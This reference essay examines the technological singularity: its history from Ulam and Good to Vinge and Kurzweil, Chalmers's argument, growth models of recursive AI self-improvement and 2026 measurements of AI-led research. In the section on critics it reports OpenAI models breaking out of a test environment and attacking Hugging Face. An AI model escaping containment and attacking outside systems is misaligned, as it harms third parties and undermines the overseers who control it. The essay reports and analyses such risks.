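# The technological singularity as a threshold for civilisational choice

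## What is the technological singularity, and in what sense is it a threshold?

The technological singularity is a supposed point, or short period, in which AI-driven change becomes too fast and too deep for earlier ways of life and methods of prediction to hold. In most accounts, the cause is a feedback loop in which AI systems get good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen, in good part because writers have used "singularity" to mean quite different things since the 1950s.

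The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. A function has a singularity where it stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at zero. The 2026 essay *Is This the Singularity?* defines an astrophysical singularity as a place where gravity is so strong that the equations for spacetime no longer make sense. People who apply the word to technology borrow the idea that a rule can work well up to some point and give no answer beyond it.

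### Where the idea came from

The earliest known use of "singularity" for human history is one sentence in an obituary. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend and fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence does not mention machine intelligence. It is a paraphrase, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word. Ulam (1957) had also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he wrote the first draft of the memoir in haste, so the phrasing is weak evidence of what von Neumann thought.

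A timeline by Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the mechanism behind the singularity to Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) turned that expectation into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, that one a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

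Good called an ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of the passage sometimes omit this proviso, although the outcome depends on it. Despite the proviso, his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" to the creation of minds greater than our own. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as its earliest citation. Once people create such minds, Vinge wrote, history reaches a turning point that nobody can see past, which he likened to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. This worried him partly as a novelist, because a writer who wants to set an intelligible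 story more than a century ahead has to include a nuclear war in the intervening years to slow progress.

Ten years later, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, gave the idea its best-known form. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" trials in their heads. Vinge argued that minds able to run such trials faster still would open a similar gap, and that human models of the world would then have to be discarded. He insisted that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity; without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs. He later distinguished his view on this point from that of von Neumann, whose singularity, as Vinge understood it, needed only very advanced technology.

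The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises his forecast: AI reaches human level around 2029, and humans and computers essentially merge around 2045. Kurzweil differs from Good and Vinge in the weight he puts on a long, steady acceleration of technology as a whole.

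### Chalmers's argument

The discussion went on mostly outside universities until the philosopher David Chalmers took it up. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's paragraph as premises and a conclusion, so that an opponent has to say which premise is false. In his notation AI means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

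1. Equivalence: before long, AI will exist.
2. Extension: if AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Amplification: if AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Conclusion: before too long, AI++ will exist.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. This condition allows for choice, because if a government banned the research worldwide, superintelligence would not arrive even though all three premises would still be true.

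Chalmers gives two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

Whether people can extend AI to greater intelligence depends on how they first build it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible in any obvious way. Emulating a brain more accurately gives only the same brain. Machine learning looks extendible, because researchers can improve the algorithm and train for longer.

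The argument depends mostly on amplification. If the first system more intelligent than its creators, by a margin δ, can build a successor at least δ better than itself, and each successor can do the same, then enough steps lead to superintelligence. This requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He notes that the thesis could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. For example, if a 10 percent gain yields a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above where it began. Chalmers answers that the thesis only needs to hold for one class of systems over a limited number of steps, say a hundred.

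Chalmers also does not need to assume that intelligence is a single measurable thing. His argument can start from programming ability alone, which would grow explosively if better programmers could make still better programming systems. Other abilities would then grow explosively too, but only as far as they correlate with programming ability. He finds such a correlation more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy, and doubts that wisdom would increase as fast as the ability to calculate.

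Someone could accept all four lines of Chalmers's argument and still expect the transition to take two generations, because he stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He thinks a shorter gap is reasonable, since AI+ would probably run on hardware much faster than a brain, but that is an added premise.

### Three meanings of one word

Chalmers credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with dividing the uses of "singularity" into three schools in 2007. The division is still useful because each school places the threshold at a different point.

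For Good's school a singularity is an *intelligence explosion*, a sharp AI-driven acceleration of AI progress in which years of advances take months or less. The process behind it is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. The threshold is a level of ability, and a fact about the machines: at some stage they can keep the loop going. How far the loop must run before the name applies is less settled. Chalmers measures against the most intelligent individual human, while Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) ask for systems that far surpass biological humanity as a whole. (There is also a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity in a finite time. Chalmers notes that known physics rules this out.)

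Vinge's school uses "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction. In this sense, the threshold depends on the observer, and it shifts as forecasters learn more or as the event comes closer.

Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, gives the weakest grounds for calling the singularity a threshold. When a quantity doubles at a constant rate, its curve looks the same at every date once the scale is adjusted, so choosing one date as the singularity requires some other reason. Kurzweil's reason is the merger of humans and machines. Not all readers interpret him this way, and Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes to him an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress.

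A forecaster who plots how much computing a dollar buys, from 1950 to the present, and extends the line to 2045 fully accepts the long acceleration. She does not need Good's loop, because human engineers could produce every doubling on her chart, so proof that self-improving AI is impossible would not refute her view. But she has to reject Vinge's limit, at least for the quantity she is plotting, because her line extends into the years in which he thinks models fail.

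### Three claims that people run together

Behind the definitions lie three claims about the world. The labels are this reference's own.

- The *speed claim*: AI progress would accelerate beyond the pace at which societies adapt.
- The *irreversibility claim*: some outcomes of the transition could never be undone.
- The *leverage claim*: decisions made before or during the transition largely determine how it ends.

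A fast change need not be permanent, and a permanent change need not depend on what people do just beforehand, though people often present these ideas about the singularity together, as if each implied the next.

A very fast change can still be reversed. In the spring of 2020, airlines and governments grounded most of the world's passenger flights within a few weeks, far faster than airports, hotels or airline staff could adjust, yet by 2024 passenger traffic had passed its earlier peak. A change brought about by AI would be irreversible only if something about the outcome itself prevented reversal. Two such outcomes are often discussed. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. *Lock-in* is a state in which values, rulers or institutions persist for an extremely long time because nothing can displace them. Either could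 also arrive slowly, so the claim that the change will be irreversible neither follows from nor depends on the claim that it will be fast.

A transition can be permanent without giving the people living through it any leverage over the outcome. The asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs had permanent effects, but no decision influenced it. Competition might push every AI developer and every government to the same result, whoever is in charge. Or the decisions that matter might come long after the transition, when the people making them know more.

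Vinge's 1993 essay gives people almost no control over whether the singularity arrives, but some influence over how it turns out. He held that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings so large a competitive advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. But he also wrote that humans are the initiators, free to set initial conditions that make the result less hostile, and compared this to starting an avalanche with a small push. He added that it may not be clear which push is the right one. This makes the influence hard to use, since a decision can settle the outcome without the person who makes it knowing which way.

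The singularity is a threshold for civilisational choice only if the irreversibility and leverage claims both hold. If the outcome were reversible, a society could correct its mistakes afterwards, and a society with no influence over the outcome would have no choice to make.

### "We are in the singularity"

Since 2025 several leaders of AI companies have described the singularity as already under way. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was past the event horizon and that "the takeoff has started". In physics the event horizon is the outer boundary of a black hole. Nothing that crosses it can return, and the singularity lies further in. A traveller who crosses the horizon of a large enough black hole notices nothing unusual at the time. Taken seriously, the image therefore implies that the change is irreversible, but it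 also fits a world in which daily life goes on as before. Altman stressed this continuity, writing that robots did not yet walk the streets and people still died of disease. He also wrote, as quoted by TechRadar, that "the singularity happens bit by bit", which fits the sense of the singularity as a long acceleration.

Fortune (2025) interpreted the horizon differently, as the point at which AI begins to improve itself, but self-improvement can stop after it has started. At the start of the post, Altman supported his claim by saying that existing systems are smarter than people in many ways and that the hardest scientific insights are already won. These reasons concern how far AI has come and don't show that nobody could turn back.

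By July 2026 Altman was saying on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, had been saying much the same since January, when he called 2026 "the year of Singularity", as Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* records. When Musk repeated the claim in the summer, he also said that AI is already superhuman at many things, as Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. That remark describes ability, not self-reinforcing progress or a failure of prediction, so on its own it fits none of the three meanings.

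Other leaders chose their words more carefully. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which implies that it is still ahead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential", which doesn't imply a threshold.

The fullest statement came in October 2026 from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), Clark said that the year had brought convincing evidence that the singularity "has now begun". He meant a loop wider than Good's, in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these support more capable AI. He expected the general acceleration of science to come in the following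 years. A Polish report of the lecture, TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić"*, describes the singularity as the moment when AI starts to move beyond human control. But it also reports Clark's view that AI remains under human control, with only a few years left to put safeguards in place. So Clark's singularity can begin while people still control AI, and his warning about the few years left is a leverage claim.

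Whether the loop has begun depends on how much of the work humans may still do. Axios reported in August 2026 that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, because humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Clark had used a stricter standard in an essay that spring. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, his standard was a system that trains a more powerful successor with no human involved. He treated that as a forecast. His October statement is consistent with it only if the singularity starts well before AI can run the whole loop without humans.

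Critics have mostly attacked the stronger meanings. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some observers took this as a sign that the singularity had come. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still pursuing a task humans had set and that OpenAI could still shut them down. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. He then tried several definitions himself, arguing that people can still switch the systems off, that they have not merged with machines through brain implants, and that the promised age of abundance has not come.

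These are good objections to the claim that humans have lost control or that ordinary life has been transformed. They are much weaker against Altman's gradual version. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, if the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal, each new AI ability can count as a further sign of it, and it becomes hard to name an observation that would count against it.

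## By what mechanism could AI progress become self-accelerating?

Good and Chalmers argued that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an accelerating chain of improvements. Whether the chain accelerates or fades depends on how much each improvement adds to research capacity and how much harder the next one is to find. Economists compare these two effects using a model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the growth of whole economies. Most recent work on the intelligence explosion applies this model to AI software.

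### The growth model

Let A be the quality of AI software. Researchers usually measure it as efficiency, so that A doubles when a developer can get the same result with half the computing power. Let E be the amount of research labour. The model is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

with a constant in front that only sets the unit of time. The exponent λ describes what happens when more people work at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β. If the research staff never grows, this rate falls as A rises, and at β = 1 it halves with every doubling of A.

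Human organisations sustain progress by hiring, but automated research can gain labour from better software. If the software of an AI system that can do research becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many copies. The effective number of researchers, E, is then proportional to software efficiency, A. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) adopt this step in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They extend it from more efficient systems to more able ones only by assuming that the effective number of researchers also rises in proportion to gains in ability, which they concede is questionable.

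With E proportional to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), so whether growth accelerates depends on which exponent is larger. The usual measure is the ratio r = λ/β, called the *returns to research effort*. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows, and progress slows but never stops. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel and A grows at a constant exponential rate. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table gives an example of each case, starting from a first doubling of 4.5 months.

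| λ | β | r | First four doublings (months) | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 4.5, 5.6, 6.9, 8.6 | about 9 years |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | about 3½ years |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 | about 17 months |

The values in the last row are averages of the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use. At these values, research labour has to grow by about 65 percent for each doubling of A to keep the pace steady. Under full automation it grows by 100 percent, because E doubles whenever A does, and the surplus speeds up the next doubling. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. After nine doublings, the software is 512 times as good as at the start and is improving more than ten times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

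In this report, r always means λ/β. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for the whole exponent on A in the combined equation, which is 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 in the same cases, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values generally differ. For λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and Ord's exponent is 1.2. In the worked example both are about 1.39 only because β is close to 1.

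### Where the infinity comes from

If each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The series 4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + 2.0 + … adds up to about 19 months, at which point the equation gives infinite software quality. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds the same total when the first doubling is fixed at 4.5 months. The first nine doublings take 17 of the 19 months, and the infinitely many that remain take about seven weeks.

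The model must fail before it reaches infinite intelligence, because hardware runs at a finite speed and some problems have to be solved in sequence. Li and colleagues cite a precedent. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the same kind of curve to two thousand years of world population, and it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve described the past well enough, but the feedback changed when people stopped turning greater wealth into ever larger families. Something similar would have to interrupt an intelligence explosion, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1. Ord thinks the model could still be useful if it held for several orders of magnitude before then, just as exponential growth usefully describes the early stages of many things that later level off.

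Even if all the parameters were known, chance would make the date uncertain. Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random. If progress consists of many small ideas, each a 1 percent gain, the explosion falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months in nine runs out of ten. If each idea doubles the quality of the software, the range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months. They present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

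### How good are the estimates of r?

Chan and colleagues take their values from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by the research institute Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research input by the number of papers in each field from year to year, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of unique authors. For output, Ho and Whitfill used existing estimates of how fast each field's software had become more efficient. Roughly, r is above 1 if output doubled more often than input did.

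The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues conclude that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation if r stayed constant and nothing else slowed it. But the 90 percent credible intervals are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and, for language models, from 1.07 to 3.21. In two of the three fields the interval includes values below 1, so the loop may not accelerate at all. Li and colleagues use a probability distribution that matches the narrowest of these intervals, with β held at 1.01, and find a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. In about one in seven of the cases where r is above 1, growth takes more than five years to blow up.

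The input data are also poor, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge, because ideas spread between fields. For example, the residual connections in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from work on computer vision, which a count of language papers misses. They suspect that a wider count would raise r, because academic research has grown more slowly than the AI companies have. Chan and colleagues give a reason why r may be overestimated. Software and computing power grew together over the years in question, and some software advances, such as the transformer, help much more at large scale. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore be a return to added computing power, which would not grow fast enough in an explosion driven by software alone. However, most estimates leave out gains made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

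Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that does not depend on papers. They combined the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025, weighting compute at two-thirds and labour at one-third, and compared the result with the growth of training efficiency. Their figures give an r of roughly 0.96, which is just below the threshold of 1, while the other estimates are above it. Given the uncertainty, the difference is hardly a contradiction.

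The tenfold figure relies on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Most economists assume that λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. The available data constrain the ratio r = λ/β better than either exponent alone, but the timetable depends on the difference between the exponents. Keeping r at 1.39 while capping λ at 1 lowers β to 0.72. Each doubling then takes 0.82 times as long as the last, and a tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years instead of a year and a half. The conclusion still holds, but the original figure is only approximate.

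The calculation is also cautious because it starts from today's pace and counts only the compounding that follows. Chan and colleagues expect a large initial jump. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (a token is the fragment of text a language model produces in one step). In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used around 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers, but on those figures OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than current ones.

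A thousandfold increase in labour is too large a jump to put straight into the equation, which at λ = 1.40 would multiply the pace by about 16,000 overnight. Ho and Whitfill object that the model has no limit on how much research people can do in parallel, although researchers can't learn from an experiment until it finishes. Jones wrote the model for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a jump like this.

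### Why the length of each round matters

Another weakness of the equation is that it treats progress as continuous, so that each improvement immediately helps with the next. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that real feedback loops proceed in steps. Someone has to design a system, train it and deploy it before it can contribute to its successor. He calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time*, a term borrowed from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

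If every round takes three months, only finitely many rounds fit between now and any later date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A stays finite, however large the steps become. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never drop below some minimum, such as a day. A can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds happen before then, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for the rounds' total length to stay finite. Rounds of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, add up to one year. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so no singularity results.

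Under Ord's theorem, a singularity occurs if and only if the times taken by successive rounds add up to a finite total and A grows without bound. In one of his examples, each round multiplies A by 2^A, but the nth round takes 1/n units of time. No singularity occurs, because those times add up to infinity. In the other, round n adds only 1/n to A but takes 1/n^1.01 units of time, a barely perceptible difference in timing, and A goes to infinity at a finite date. Whether a singularity occurs therefore depends almost entirely on how the rounds shorten rather than on the size of the gains.

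This leaves a wide range of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. Ord's example is the equation dA/dt = A log A. The growth rate, log A, keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, but it rises too slowly for A to become infinite in finite time. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so if A went from 10 to 100 in one period, it would reach 10,000 in the next and 100 million in the one after. Such an equation could arise if the number of automated researchers were proportional to A and each became a little more productive as their numbers grew. Continuous models produce this kind of growth only with a particular formula, but Ord argues that it is the normal result of strong feedback once each round of improvement takes time.

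Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using Chan and colleagues' equation. They add a fixed delay before new software joins the research workforce and prove that any such delay, however short, removes the singularity. Progress could still be worryingly fast. With a delay of three months and r at 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software would go from a thousand to a million times better than at the start in about half a year.

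The result rules out infinitely fast progress, but not a dangerous pace. Ord says that if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate.

Training a frontier model can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, who found no direct evidence on how much this would limit the speed of each round of improvement. Rounds could be shorter than a full training run because developers can improve the same model repeatedly after its main training, and more efficient methods reach a given level of ability sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes the optimistic case that software progress would keep shortening both training runs and experiments, so neither would set a fixed limit. Ord doubts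 that this can go on for long. Some loops take seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites the software that connects it to its tools, but they cover a small part of what makes a system good at research and soon run out of improvements. Loops that go through chip-making equipment can take decades. He thinks the pace will most likely climb from its human rate to a much higher machine rate as rounds get shorter, and stay there for a time before progress levels off as the systems approach some ceiling.

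### Compute and data

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) break the self-improvement loop into links and ask what could weaken the link from better AI to faster research. Shortages of human labour, data or computing power could each do so. Computing power is needed simultaneously to run the automated researchers, carry out their experiments and train the next system.

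Experiments are the hardest of these to dismiss, because most proposed improvements fail and researchers find this out by trying them. Ho and Whitfill consider a simple case in which compute accounts for two-thirds of research output and labour for one-third, so that doubling labour alone raises output by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26 percent. If the stock of compute stays fixed while automated researchers multiply, the effective r is only a third of the estimated one, which puts all their estimates below 1. The central range of 1.2 to 1.9, on which the tenfold speed-up rests, becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and the feedback loop dies out.

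Better software might make up for this cut. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. If experiments of a constant size are enough, progress raises both inputs, because effective compute grows even when the number of chips doesn't. But if an experiment is informative only when it is close in size to the best current systems, the saving disappears, because developers will use the same efficiency gains to build bigger systems and the experiments will have to grow with them.

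Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on research compute and wages to estimate how easily AI developers can replace compute with thinking. In their baseline model the two are good substitutes, and compute need not stop an explosion. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, so more thinking achieves little without more compute. Both models use the same limited data. The answer therefore depends on how well small experiments predict what works at large scale, which nobody outside the companies has established. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and that automated researchers might get better at it.

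A compute bottleneck could also leave room for a large speed-up. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a standard formula in which labour and compute are mild complements, and finds that an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. This ceiling comes from giving the two inputs equal weight and setting the formula's substitution parameter at −0.2. At −0.4, which makes the inputs somewhat stronger complements, the ceiling drops to about sixfold. A thirtyfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into four months, which is an intelligence explosion by any ordinary standard, at least until the easier ideas run out. At sixfold, the same progress would take about twenty months, which is less clearly an explosion. Both parameter values are guesses, because no one has measured the parameter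 well.

A shortage of data could slow the loop more in some fields than in others. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, according to Chan and colleagues, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have got round this by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of the answers. The same method suits much of AI research, because an agent can change a training method and measure whether the result improved. It mostly doesn't suit biology, where experiments have to wait for cells and patients to respond. An intelligence explosion might therefore move faster in AI research and programming than in fields that depend on laboratory results.

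### Tasks that resist automation

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research. Until it does, the work people still have to do may limit how fast research goes. To account for this, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large collection of tasks that all contribute to the result and can only partly replace one another. AI progress then helps through capability gains, which increase the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency gains, which increase how much work a given amount of compute does on the tasks already automated.

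Neither greater efficiency nor greater capability is enough for an explosion on its own. If AI can perform half the tasks and its efficiency rises without limit, people concentrate on the other half. With Tadepalli's central estimate of how far tasks can substitute for each other, total research output then reaches at most about six times what the human staff could produce unaided. If AI can perform nine-tenths of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Capability gains raise this limit but supply no extra labour, so if efficiency stands still, developers spread the same compute over more and more tasks and gain little. An explosion requires both kinds of return to exceed 1, and the smaller of the two determines the pace. Automation need not be complete, but the share of work left to humans must keep shrinking fast enough.

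Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, based mainly on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. He estimates the return on efficiency, which corresponds more closely to r, at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he randomly samples all his inputs to reflect their uncertainty, an explosion occurs in 49 percent of draws. Few inputs affect this result as much as the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Explosions occur in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

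The 49 percent from Tadepalli's model estimates only whether automated thinking could replace human thinking fast enough, because the model leaves out the compute that experiments and training require. A reader who takes the compute problem seriously should choose a lower figure. The more useful finding is that tasks that resist automation, which sceptics often stress, seem to be the weaker of the model's two constraints. However, the capability estimate assumes that progress on measured software tasks carries over to the whole of AI research. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* is more sceptical, predicting that AI will become far better than people at completing a programming task or finding a bug, while software work as a whole stays subject to largely the same constraints. If so, a long list of mastered tasks would overstate how much of the work AI had taken over.

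All of this concerns software on a fixed stock of hardware. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) study several research sectors that feed one another, so that better AI helps to design better chips and better chips run more AI. As Chan and colleagues summarise the result, automating research in both software and hardware could in principle set off an explosion even though some tasks resist automation, provided that automation proceeds quickly enough. Including hardware eases the shortage of compute because the loop can now produce more chips, but it also lengthens the generation time because factories take years to build. Davidson and colleagues derive conditions for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, which Ord thinks real delays prevent. Their result is best taken as showing that unautomated tasks are not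 a decisive obstacle, and it gives little idea of how fast such a loop would run.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the best-known general argument against such acceleration in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this would require extraordinary growth sustained for a long time, and that such a claim needs correspondingly strong evidence. In his view, neither Chalmers nor Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), provides it.

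He also gives reasons to expect slower growth. Good ideas become harder to find. The part of a process that improves least tends to limit the speed of the whole. Computing hardware will run into physical limits. Exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear improvements in performance, for example in chess and Go programs.

The growth model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β. Chan and colleagues accept that research in fields from computer hardware to drug development has needed more and more people to sustain the same rate of progress, but this alone does not show that r is below 1. In the worked example, each doubling of software quality requires 65 percent more labour than the last, and the loop still accelerates because each doubling increases the available labour by more than that. The historical record also comes from fields where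 better products did not do the research. Thorstad's point counts against acceleration only if r is measured to be below 1, and the estimates fall on both sides of 1.

Ord responds to the argument that game-playing programs have improved only linearly. Chess and Go programs are usually rated in Elo, which is a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of winning. Linear gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in the odds against a fixed opponent. Neither scale is the true one, so linear gains in Elo tell us little about how fast intelligence grows. By the same reasoning, an exponential curve on some other benchmark is not evidence of an explosion. Testing for a self-accelerating loop requires measuring how much faster a better system does AI research, and Thorstad's demand for evidence on that point is still fair.

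Proponents and sceptics agree that physical limits exist but disagree about how far away they are. Thorstad's remark about bottlenecks has held up best. Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute is a precise version of that remark, but Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't settle whether the correction is right.

The burden of proof depends on the size of the claim. Thorstad set it for a rise in general intelligence by orders of magnitude. An intelligence explosion requires only much faster progress, and in Chan and colleagues' example nine doublings of software efficiency are enough to produce one. Their equation does not convert those doublings into general intelligence. Ord observes that the standard models describe a "labour explosion", in which the same kind of researcher becomes cheaper and more numerous, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.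 A vast number of mediocre researchers may never match one brilliant one. If so, gains in ability would matter more than these models imply, and gains in efficiency, which have the least bad estimates, would matter less.

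## How near is such a point, and would anyone recognise it in time?

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. A September 2026 estimate still puts the feedback loop below the strength it would need to sustain itself, but a different choice of one input would reverse that conclusion. If an intelligence explosion began, even an observer with perfect records could need most of a year to tell it apart from ordinary fast progress.

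### What the companies measure

The share of code written by AI is the easiest thing to measure. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code at Anthropic in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because somebody has to check the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company. Anthropic calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part.

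Estimates of the resulting gain differ widely. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but staff estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

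Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads", meaning work that Claude completes on its own with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so a blind spot in their judgement of research could affect both the work and its score. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast AI improves. If Claude did a quarter of the research at the same speed as the people it replaced, the index would rise just as far, but progress would not accelerate.

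OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is the company's own account of AI's role in its research. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that this can easily sound like three extra researchers per person. But the figure counts the time agents spend running, so an agent that spends all day on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. Li and colleagues therefore treat it as an operational indicator, not a measure of effective research labour. They add that OpenAI itself names growing computing power as a confounder in its report and says that human steering still matters.

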